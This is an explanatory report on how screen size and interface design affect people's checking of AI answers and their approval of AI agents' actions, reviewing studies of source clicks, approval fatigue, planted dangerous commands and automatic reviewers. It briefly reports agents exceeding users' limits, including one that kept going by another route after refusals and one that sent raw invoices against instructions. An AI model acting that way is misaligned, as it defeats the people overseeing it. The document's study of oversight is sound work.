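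None of the newer experiments described here kept the advice the same and changed only its position. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations but did not test this. Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that the team wanted to study how to present AI output in a way that encourages people to think critically about it.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) also examined when advice appears, using a task in which people decided whether two faces matched. In one condition, they saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own judgment. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, and a mistaken answer 41% of the time when the advice was right. People followed the AI less often in this condition than when they always saw its advice, but their overall performance did not differ significantly.

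This method requires people to have an opinion before they see the AI's answer. Someone who asks for the starting dose of labetalol usually doesn't have one. An alternative is to show the evidence first. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop system for food scientists that does this. It was built after five people using an ordinary chat interface showed signs of fixing on its answers and trusting it too much. Six food scientists then tried the new system, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study was too small to measure whether they caught more errors. It also found that people could not notice missing information if it was in neither the evidence nor their own knowledge.

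On a phone, where text appears is closely tied to when people read it. Phone users generally read whatever is at the top first, while desktop users can glance at a source before finishing the answer. Putting the key source passage above the answer might therefore be more effective on a phone than on a PC. This is an inference, and people might just scroll past the passage.

### How a phone layout might change these effects

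The table lists how a phone app is likely to handle each feature and how that might affect checking. All these predictions are inferences from experiments that did not compare phones with PCs.

| Feature | Likely phone layout | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Shortens it or folds it away | People accept fewer answers, both right and wrong |
| Contradiction within an explanation | Puts the two statements on different screens | Fewer people notice it |
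| Source links | Shrinks them to icons or moves them below the answer | People accept more wrong answers |
| Passage from the source | Opens it over the answer | People have to remember the claim while they read |
| Highlighted figures | Keeps them, since color takes up no space | Little change, except where glare makes the colors faint |
| Search results | Moves them to another page | Little change for people who go there, but fewer will |
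| Video beside a chat | Covers the chat with the video | Fewer people watch before they answer |

A phone layout could sometimes reduce over-reliance by hiding explanations, because Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. But an app that also hides the sources would remove the feature that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The worst combination would be a short, confident explanation on the first screen with the sources out of view. The smartwatch experiment gives reason for concern, because its icons were quick to read and raised acceptance without giving people any outside evidence.

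The hotel experiments make the predictions about hidden evidence more plausible, because many people chose a room without opening the pages with the rest of the information. The predictions are weaker for features that people already ignore on a PC. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, so moving the links can't make those people check less.

A randomized comparison would not have to be especially large. The number of people needed on each device, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is approximately:

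n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's individual over-reliance rates and δ is the difference between devices. If σ is 30 percentage points, which is reasonable when each person sees only four wrong answers, detecting a 7-point difference takes about 290 people on each device, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 140. Møller and colleagues recruited more people than either comparison would need.

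Testing whether a feature such as source links helps less on phones would be harder. It means comparing two differences, which requires four groups, each twice as large. Detecting a 7-point change in the benefit of sources would take about 2,300 people if each person used only one device and saw only one version of the answers.

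## Records of how often people open the sources behind an answer

Links to sources can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, but most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened any. Usage records show what people do when no researcher is asking them to judge an answer. On Wikipedia, phone users opened sources about a quarter as often as PC users. People seldom open the sources behind AI answers either, but the studies that measured this left out phones or combined them with PCs. The best evidence of a difference between devices therefore comes from human-written Wikipedia articles rather than AI answers.

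### Wikipedia citations

In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of the English Wikipedia, excluding editors and bots, used citations during four weeks in March and April 2019. Phones accounted for 62% of page loads, but most interactions with citations took place on PCs.

A Wikipedia citation is a small number after a claim. It leads to an entry in the reference list at the bottom of the article, and about 80% of entries link to the source itself. The researchers recorded five kinds of interaction:

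- **Hover:** the reader rests the mouse pointer on the number, and a preview of the reference stays open for more than a second.
- **Footnote click:** the reader clicks or taps the number to see the reference.
- **Source click:** the reader follows a link from the reference to the source.
- **Return click:** the reader clicks an arrow in the reference list to go back to the claim.
- **Other external click:** the reader follows a link to another website from outside the reference list.

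Hovering was by far the most common interaction on PCs. Touchscreens have no equivalent, because a phone normally detects a finger only when it touches the screen. Phone readers had to tap a reference's number to see it, and this was their most common interaction. Counting all interactions therefore favors PCs, where a pointer that happens to rest on a number for a second is included.

Source clicks allow a fairer comparison. PC readers opened at least one source in 0.56% of page views and phone readers in 0.13%, so the PC rate was about 4.3 times as high. The share of these page views that took place on PCs was:

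PC share = (0.38 × 0.56)/(0.38 × 0.56 + 0.62 × 0.13) ≈ 73%

PCs had 38% of the page loads but about 73% of the page views in which someone opened a source. Hovering can't explain this gap, because it is still wide when hovers are excluded.

The size of the gap depends on how the pages are averaged. When the researchers left out pages with fewer than 100 views, the PC rate was about 3.2 times the phone rate. When they gave every page equal weight, it was about twice as high (1.1% versus 0.52%). That second average is noisy because it includes many pages that hardly anyone read, but it suggests that part of the gap may come from people reading different pages on phones than on PCs.

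After clicking a footnote number, PC readers went straight on to open a source 34% of the time and phone readers 0.5% of the time, but a click doesn't show the same interest in the source on both devices. PC readers can see the reference by hovering over the number, and they went on to click only 6.5% of the time, so those who clicked probably wanted the source. Phone readers may tap the number just to find out what the source is.

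The logging may also have affected the phone figures. Piccardi and colleagues define a source click as a click on a link in the reference section. If their logs missed links that people opened from a preview on the phone, the true phone rate would be higher.

Readers chose their own devices, so some of the gap could come from differences between the people who chose each one. Reading on a bus or with a poor connection could also explain some of it. The records are also more than seven years old. Although they are good evidence that phone readers opened fewer sources, they only weakly indicate how much of the difference the screen caused.

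### AI answers in observed sessions

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but gave them no instructions about references. Participants used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

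These rates are very low for people whose task was to judge accuracy. However, 12 students are too few to rank the systems reliably, and some of them may have already known the answers. The researchers measured attention only through mouse movements and clicks, so the results don't cover phones.

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) compared Google's ordinary search with answer engines, which write an answer and cite web pages. Over video calls, they watched 21 people ask questions about their own fields and about public debates. Most of the participants had a PhD or were studying for one. Each person used Google and one answer engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You Chat).

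| Average number of sources | Answer engines | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Hovered over | about 2 | about 12 |
| Clicked | about 1 | about 4 |

In ordinary search, people open pages to find an answer, so many of the four clicks were not checks. The answer engines also displayed only about 4.3 sources on average, which left less to open. The click counts therefore don't show that people checked a quarter as much with answer engines. The participants probably opened more sources than they would have at home, because the researchers encouraged them to explore the results in depth and describe their thoughts aloud.

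This study also involved people with a mouse or trackpad, since it counted hovers. Some participants found it useful to hover over a sentence in Bing Copilot to see its source. A phone app would need a different way to show sources.

### AI summaries in usage records

Larger records include phone use but don't report it separately. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

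Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), which draws on the same data, covers web browsers on desktops, laptops and mobile devices. Pew says participants had to install a tracking app on at least one device, and that the records included information about the device. But someone who installed the app only on a laptop would contribute no phone searches. Searches in Google's phone app would also be missing if the data cover only browsers.

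The 1% figure is an estimate, because the researchers inferred clicks from the next address each person visited. As Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains, they repeated the searches in April and counted only the first three sources in each summary. They would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on one that had disappeared from the summary by April. They may also have overcounted, because they treated a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click on the summary. These problems could shift the rate somewhat, but they are unlikely to hide widespread use of the sources.

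Pew could compare phones with PCs using the data it already has. About 12,600 searches produced a summary, so a click rate of 1% means very roughly 130 clicks. That is probably enough to detect a gap as wide as Wikipedia's, but not a small one.

People were much more likely to open cited articles in an experiment at The Washington Post. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed searches on the newspaper's website by 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned some readers to see an AI answer, with up to five cited articles, above the usual results.

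| What readers did next after a search | Usual results only | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article cited in an AI answer | – | 14.3% |
| Opened another article from the results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The 24,700 searches produced only about 14,400 substantive answers, so readers opened a cited article roughly once for every four answers. Readers may have found some of these articles in the ordinary results, because the researchers counted any opened article that an AI answer had already cited in the same session.

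The large difference from Google makes sense because people who search a newspaper's archive often want to read an article, while many Google users want a quick fact. The cited articles were also on the same website, and readers already knew its quality. So the Google figure is probably a better guide for short factual questions, such as the usual dose of a drug.

About 29% of the readers who saw AI answers were on mobile devices, but the 14.3% click rate combines all devices, so it doesn't show whether phone and PC readers differed. The two rates could have been equal, or they could have been about 18% on PCs and 4% on phones if phones accounted for 29% of searches and PC readers were 4.3 times as likely to open a cited article, as they were on Wikipedia.

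### Taps between a claim and its evidence

One possible reason for a gap between devices is that reaching a source takes more actions on a phone. The table gives the fewest actions a reader needed to reach a source. AI companies change their layouts often, so these counts may hold only for the dates shown.

| Interface | Observed | On a PC | On a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia citation | April 2019 | Hover to see the reference, then one click to open the source | One tap to see the reference, then another to open the source |
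| Google AI summary | April 2025 | One click on a source beside the summary | Two taps if the sources are behind "Show more" |
| AI chatbots with hover previews | July 2025 | Hover for a preview, or one click to open the source | No hovering, so at least one tap for either |

The Google comparison comes from Chapekis and colleagues. In a desktop browser, the page showed up to three sources to the right of the summary, with a "Show all" button for the rest. On a phone, it might show none until the user tapped "Show more." The layout causes this difference, since Google could have put one source's name in the first few lines.

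The chatbot row is partly an inference. Ouyang and Narechania found that all nine systems put clickable references in the text, and seven also showed previews on hover. Six could show references in a sidebar, which fits next to the answer on a PC but usually not on a phone.

Requiring an extra tap can greatly reduce how many people open a source. For example, if 10% of readers would tap a visible source, but only 30% of them would first tap "Show more" to find it, the share who reach the source falls to 3%.

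Readers who open a source still have to find the right passage. Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists, made this easier by showing excerpts from the source. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout between February and August 2025. Clicking a citation in a report opened a card with excerpts that supported the claim, so a reader could reach the passage in one click, or two if that section of the report was collapsed.

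Users' click rate on this evidence rose by 27% between their first query and their fourth. They may have learned that the excerpts were useful, although people who give up after one query may also be less inclined to check. The figures combine all users, so they do not show whether the rate also rose among phone users. Scientists looking for literature also have more reason than most people to read sources.

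### Reasons to open a source or leave it closed

People often open a source for reasons other than checking a claim. Piccardi and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles matched on topic, popularity and other features. Readers opened sources in 0.68% of views of short articles and 0.27% of views of long ones. They also opened more sources from lower-quality articles, and were especially likely to open references about births, deaths and relationships. The researchers conclude that readers mostly go to sources for information the article lacks. If so, the share of page views with a source click overstates how often people checked a claim.

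Usage records can also miss checks. Someone might compare an AI summary with the text under the ordinary Google results without clicking anything. At The Washington Post, readers with AI answers were twice as likely to search again, and some may have done so to confirm the answer. In Asta's tool for finding papers, clicks on links to papers fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth query. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the list of results already gave experienced users enough context. Better evidence on the first screen could therefore reduce clicks while making checking easier.

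Not opening a source can also be a sensible choice. A simple way to compare the costs and benefits is that checking is worthwhile when:

p·q·L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that opening the source would reveal the error, L is the time lost by using a wrong answer, and C is the time needed to open and read the source. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, the source would reveal half of the errors, and using a wrong answer would waste ten minutes (600 seconds). Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 seconds. If checking takes 20 seconds on a PC and 40 on a phone, it is worthwhile only on the PC.

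The same person could therefore check less on a phone without being any less careful. This doesn't justify checking the labetalol answer less, because a wrong dose could do so much harm that an extra 20 seconds hardly matters. The formula also assumes that people can roughly judge how likely an answer is to be wrong. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people gave right and wrong answers similar accuracy ratings, which suggests that they often can't.

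People's existing beliefs may affect whether they open sources more than the risk of error does. Venkit and colleagues had participants ask debate questions worded to support or oppose their views, such as why zoos should or should not exist. Participants clicked on 1.7 sources on average when the question went against their views and 0.5 when it agreed with them. People may therefore check a wrong answer least when it tells them what they expect to hear. However, the participants knew that the researchers were interested in bias, which could have made them more careful with the opposing questions.

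### Different questions on phones and PCs

Phone and PC users also ask AI about different things, which makes their click rates hard to compare. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding those from business and school accounts. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour of the day. On PCs, work and career led between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and technology led at other times.

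Writing and editing for work were also among the most common uses on PCs but not on phones, where most of the leading uses were searches for information. A person who asks Copilot to polish a cover letter may get no sources to open, so counting the sources opened per conversation could make PC users look less careful than they are. Counting only answers that come with sources would remove this problem, but the comparison would still involve different kinds of questions, such as one about a symptom and one about a software setting.

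The popularity of health questions also makes it risky to assume that people open fewer sources on phones because less is at stake. A later Microsoft paper, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah's *Health Check*, examines more than half a million health conversations from January 2026 and reports that people ask about their loved ones' conditions as well as their own health. Some of these questions are surely trivial, but a wrong answer about a relative's medication could do serious harm.

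Researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of the question by comparing click rates on phones and PCs for the same kind of question. An AI company could learn more by randomly choosing which phone users see a source in the first few lines of the answer and which have to tap "Show more" to see it. If showing the source early brought phone users close to the PC rate, the layout would be the main problem. To find out whether the extra clicks helped people reject wrong answers, the company would also need to know which answers were wrong.

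## Correcting AI text and approving AI actions by touch

On a touchscreen, correcting the labetalol dose in an AI-drafted message takes several careful movements, while approving an AI agent's action takes one tap. The evidence on both tasks is indirect. The largest study of phone typing measured errors in sentences people copied, not in text an AI wrote. Several experiments have counted how many bad agent actions people approve, but none of the ones described below compared phones with PCs.

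### Errors people leave in text they type on phones

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, had 37,370 volunteers copy 15 English sentences on their own devices. They typed 36.2 words per minute on average and left uncorrected errors in 2.34% of characters. In an earlier study that used the same method with desktop keyboards, typists were about 15 words per minute faster and left half as many errors (1.17%). They also pressed backspace more often, 2.29 times per sentence compared with 1.89 on phones.

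Phone users therefore corrected less even though more errors remained. Palin and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake takes more effort on a phone. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because people can't feel the edges of the keys and have to look up from the keyboard to see what they typed. The figures don't show how many of the remaining errors people saw and chose to leave.

Self-selection may explain some of the difference, since the phone and desktop typists were different people. The phone volunteers came from a typing-test website and were 24 years old on average, and only 19% of those who started the test finished it. A subsample that matched the US population by age and gender left about as many errors (2.25%), so the full sample's youth probably didn't distort the error rate much. Typing speed did vary with age, from about 40 words per minute for people in their teens to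 about 26 for people in their fifties.

Autocorrection did not seem to reduce the errors people left in their text. People who used it without other typing aids were much faster than people who used no aids (43.4 words per minute compared with 34.8), but the two groups had almost identical error rates. The autocorrection users may have been better typists who let the software fix their mistakes.

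An AI draft is probably harder to correct than one's own typing. In a smaller field study that Palin and colleagues review, 12 people used a special keyboard on their phones for 28 days. When they noticed a mistake, they usually fixed it with one to five backspaces, which suggests they had just made it and the cursor was still nearby. An AI's mistake can be anywhere in the message, so the person has to move the cursor there first.

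### When accepting a flawed sentence is quicker than fixing it

The time needed to fix an error by hand is roughly:

F = t₁ + n/v + t₂

Here t₁ is the time to place the cursor, n is the number of characters to delete and type, v is the typing speed in characters per second, and t₂ is the time to reread the sentence. Leaving the error is quicker on average when q·L is less than F, where q is the chance that the error causes trouble and L is the time that trouble would waste.

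Suppose an AI draft puts a meeting on Tuesday instead of Thursday. Retyping the whole word means deleting seven characters and typing eight. The typing speeds below are based on the averages above, at five characters per word. The other times are assumptions.

| | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Place the cursor | 6 s | 2 s |
| Delete and type 15 characters | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Reread the sentence | 3 s | 3 s |
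| Total | 14 s | 8.5 s |

If the wrong day has a 10% chance of causing a mix-up that wastes 100 seconds, leaving it uncorrected wastes 10 seconds on average. Fixing it saves time on the PC but not on the phone. So a person could notice the same error on both devices and care about it equally, but correct it only on the PC.

Placing the cursor can matter more than typing speed. Changing 500 mg to 100 mg takes two keystrokes, but under the same assumptions it takes about 4 seconds longer on the phone, almost all of it spent placing the cursor. An app that let people tap a number and enter a new one would remove most of that difference.

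People can also ask the AI to make the change, by typing or speaking. "Change the meeting to Thursday" takes about 10 seconds to type on a phone and perhaps 2 to say. But the AI may alter other words, and speech recognition may mishear the day. Rereading a 100-word message at 300 words per minute takes 20 seconds, so asking the AI and then rereading the message would take longer than fixing the word by hand. Someone who skips the rereading saves a lot of time but may send a new error.

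Approving AI edits by touch would be much safer if the screen showed exactly what changed. Programmers already use a view called a diff, which marks the lines that differ between two versions of a file. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, people using the coding agent Codex from a phone can send it further instructions and review the resulting diffs. A message app could highlight the words the AI changed, though the user would still have to notice any error the AI left in place.

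### What a phone approval prompt shows

Several companies let people supervise coding agents from a phone while the agent works on a computer. OpenAI says users can remotely approve commands and review items such as test results, terminal output and screenshots. GitHub's *About remote control* describes answering permission requests from a phone after leaving the computer. Anthropic can send a push notification when its agent needs a decision. Its mobile app has some limits, such as not supporting certain terminal-only commands, but covers most of what a session needs.

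A phone user can often reach the same evidence as a PC user. The main difference is that they see less of it before they tap. An upright phone fits 30 or more characters on a line, so a 120-character command may wrap onto four lines. A diff with 40 lines of 80 characters each could take up 120 lines on the phone, or several screens, while a monitor could show all of it at once.

A phone notification can also arrive while the person is cooking or talking to someone, long after they last looked at the agent's work. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) presents phone use partly as a way to keep work moving with "a quick check-in." A quick look is reasonable for choosing between two designs, but it may not be enough to judge an action that depends on ten earlier steps.

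Some prompts leave out the most important information, whatever the size of the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and links 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a script can look routine without showing what the script does. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

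To decide whether to approve an action, a user may also need to know what the agent did in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent fills a file called report.csv with the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless. If the prompt describes only the last step, the user can't tell from it that the file contains the invoices, even on a large monitor.

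Prompts also differ in the answers they accept. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a choice between allowing and refusing as the minimum, while some tools let people attach comments or changes. A two-option prompt suits a small screen, but it gives no good option to someone who wants the agent to send a summary without the invoices. Typing that request on a phone takes much longer than tapping "Allow."

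### Why a high approval rate does not prove careless review

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure separates phones from PCs, and neither proves that people approve without reading, because most of the requests are probably safe. The share of requests that people reject is:

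Rejection rate = p·H + (1 − p)·F

Here p is the share of requests that are unsafe, H is again the share of unsafe requests that people reject, and F is the share of safe requests that they reject. Reviewers with very different values of H and F can all approve 97% of requests.

| Reviewer | Unsafe requests (p) | Unsafe requests rejected (H) | Safe requests rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% |
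| Catches half of the unsafe requests | 2% | 50% | about 2% |
| Rejects at random | Any share | 3% | 3% |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that the same people don't approve everything by reflex. But the comparison with commands doesn't show that they review plans more carefully for danger, because plans are easier to read and people may reject one just to improve it.

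A better test is to plant an unsafe request and count how many people catch it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

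This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but it shows less clearly why, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, meaning that they had some ability to recognize danger but were extremely ready to approve.

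The decline over a session is similarly ambiguous. If testers kept rejecting 3% of safe commands, their ability to tell unsafe commands from safe ones (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would mean they had stopped taking in the commands. If that rate fell to 0.5%, d′ would not have changed, and testers would only have needed more and more reason to object. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often testers rejected safe commands early and late in the session.

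The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also used the results to argue for its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that relying on the automatic reviewer would arguably be a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

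Older research on warnings also found that repetition dulls attention. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent messages without much thought when the messages resembled familiar ones. They also cite research by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. The Android study doesn't show whether a larger screen would have helped.

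*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval to fatigue and pressure to deliver work as well as habit, and warns against treating it as a sign of growing trust. One participant had refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the participant could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set. Someone in that position may conclude that refusing achieves little.

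People judge requests better when the requests are in plain language and more of them are bad. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task and 94% of the necessary ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. What counts as a mistake is partly a matter of opinion, though. For example, 88% of these people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have been happy for it to do.

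In that experiment, people should have refused 39% of the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. When bad requests are rare, people have little reason to expect one, so experiments that include many of them probably overestimate how well people review prompts in daily use.

### Showing the decisive detail or the whole record

A prompt could put the consequence of an action next to the buttons, where even a phone user will see it. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The d′ and c values below come from the group totals.

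| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 s |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 s |

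More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 further points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so it may not have helped.

The experiment did not vary screen size. The benefit could be larger on a phone, where a log of up to 12 steps would need scrolling but the statement would fit above the buttons. However, a one-sentence statement can leave out too much. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement.

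All the statements in the experiment were correct. A wrong one could do harm, because short AI explanations make people accept more wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore built the statements from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and linked each one to the relevant steps. They say researchers still need to test whether people notice when such a statement is wrong.

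Another option is to put everything on one page. The hotel experiments, which used actual phones, offer some support for this, since students chose better rooms when the first page showed every attribute. But a log of an agent's work is much longer than a table of hotels. People took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, and rated their workload at 44 out of 100 instead of 27. They may accept that effort for one approval a week, but probably not for fifty a day.

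### Asking only about consequential actions

Fewer prompts would leave people more time for each one, but someone first has to decide which actions need a prompt. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, studied this for phone apps in *From Interaction to Impact*. Fifteen people recorded actions that they would be uncomfortable letting an AI perform alone, and trained annotators rated the 209 complete recordings. The annotators would have let an AI carry out 27% of the actions automatically, but wanted to confirm 49% and do 24% themselves.

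The actions came from phone apps, but the people who recorded them used a virtual phone in a computer's browser. The annotators also judged screenshots of finished tasks, not prompts on a phone. The study shows which phone actions people want to confirm, but not how well they would check them on a small screen. The high share of consequential actions doesn't reflect everyday use, because the researchers had asked for such actions.

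The best AI model in the study matched the annotators' ratings for 58% of the actions, only slightly better than the 49% it would have matched by choosing "confirm" every time. Models often overestimated the stakes, and one gave the highest rating to clearing a calculator's empty history. A model that makes this mistake would bring back many of the unnecessary prompts. The models tested were much older than those now available, so current ones may do better.

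Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. For 44 participants, a model approved 8 of the necessary actions and left the other 10 requests to the person, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Those 7 made up 70% of the requests these participants saw, compared with 39% for people who decided on all 18. The participants still approved 46% of the requests that went beyond the task, slightly more than the people who decided on everything.

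Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind of action, they could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants in all three groups felt in control, so feeling in control is a poor sign of being protected. Yan added some people to the rules group without random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

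Asking for approval at better moments may be more useful than asking less often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at selected points during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut the average completion time by 13.5%. To see why, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of an error at each of 30 steps. It has a 45% chance of making at least one error, and if it makes one at step 5, catching it at step 10 saves the agent from doing the last 20 steps on a faulty basis.

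The researchers chose the checks to save time, not to catch dangerous actions, so the results don't show that people would refuse dangerous actions more often. The experiment also didn't compare phones with PCs. On a phone, each extra check could bring another notification and require the user to recall again what the agent was doing.

### Delays, undo and moving to a larger screen

An app could make people wait a few seconds before the "Allow" button works, but none of the approval experiments above tested this. People who had to look at a phone screenshot of an AI answer for at least 30 seconds still rated right and wrong answers almost the same, which suggests time alone doesn't help when the necessary facts are missing. A delay would probably work best with a statement of the action's consequence, so people have something useful to read while they wait.

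Yan proposes a different, untested kind of delay for actions that can be reversed. The agent would announce the action and start a short countdown, during which the person could cancel it. This would remove many taps, but the action would go ahead if nobody responded, even if the phone was in the person's pocket and they never saw the message.

An undo button lets people reverse an action after seeing its result. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy. This recommendation is also based on what practitioners said, not on an experiment.

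Whether an action is reversible can be hard to judge. Pairs of annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, although they agreed on the overall importance of an action 95% of the time. Some apps let users retract a message only within about two minutes, and an order is easy to cancel until it ships. Even a successful reversal can leave traces, such as an email confirming the original order. Undo helps only if the person realizes that something went wrong. For example, someone who remotely turns off a garden watering system may not find out that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

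For a complex request, the phone could offer to save the decision for a larger screen. US regulators set a similar limit in medicine when they cleared some early phone viewers for scans only for use when no workstation was available. Tools for supervising agents could add this option fairly easily, because the work stays on the computer and the phone only connects to it. None of the studies above tested whether people would use the option, or whether they would review the request more carefully at the larger screen. Waiting would also hold up the agent, which defeats much of the purpose of supervising it by phone.

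A larger screen is probably most useful for approving actions that are both hard to reverse and hard to summarize, such as a change to a company's live systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves, even though its automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. A request to spend $12 on travel insurance is easier to check on a phone because the price, the seller and the user's original instructions all fit on the screen.

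### Legal requirements for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an assistant that drafts personal emails would not normally count. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system safely, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

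The article doesn't specify a screen size or rule out oversight by phone. But if the user needed more information to interpret a request correctly, a prompt with only a short description and two buttons would be hard to reconcile with the article. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

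A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, argues that such records should also link each action to the limits the user approved. Google's protocol for agent payments already records those limits and the information presented to each party. If records like these included the phone screen as it looked when the user tapped "Allow," investigators could tell whether the user overlooked the decisive detail or it was not on the screen.
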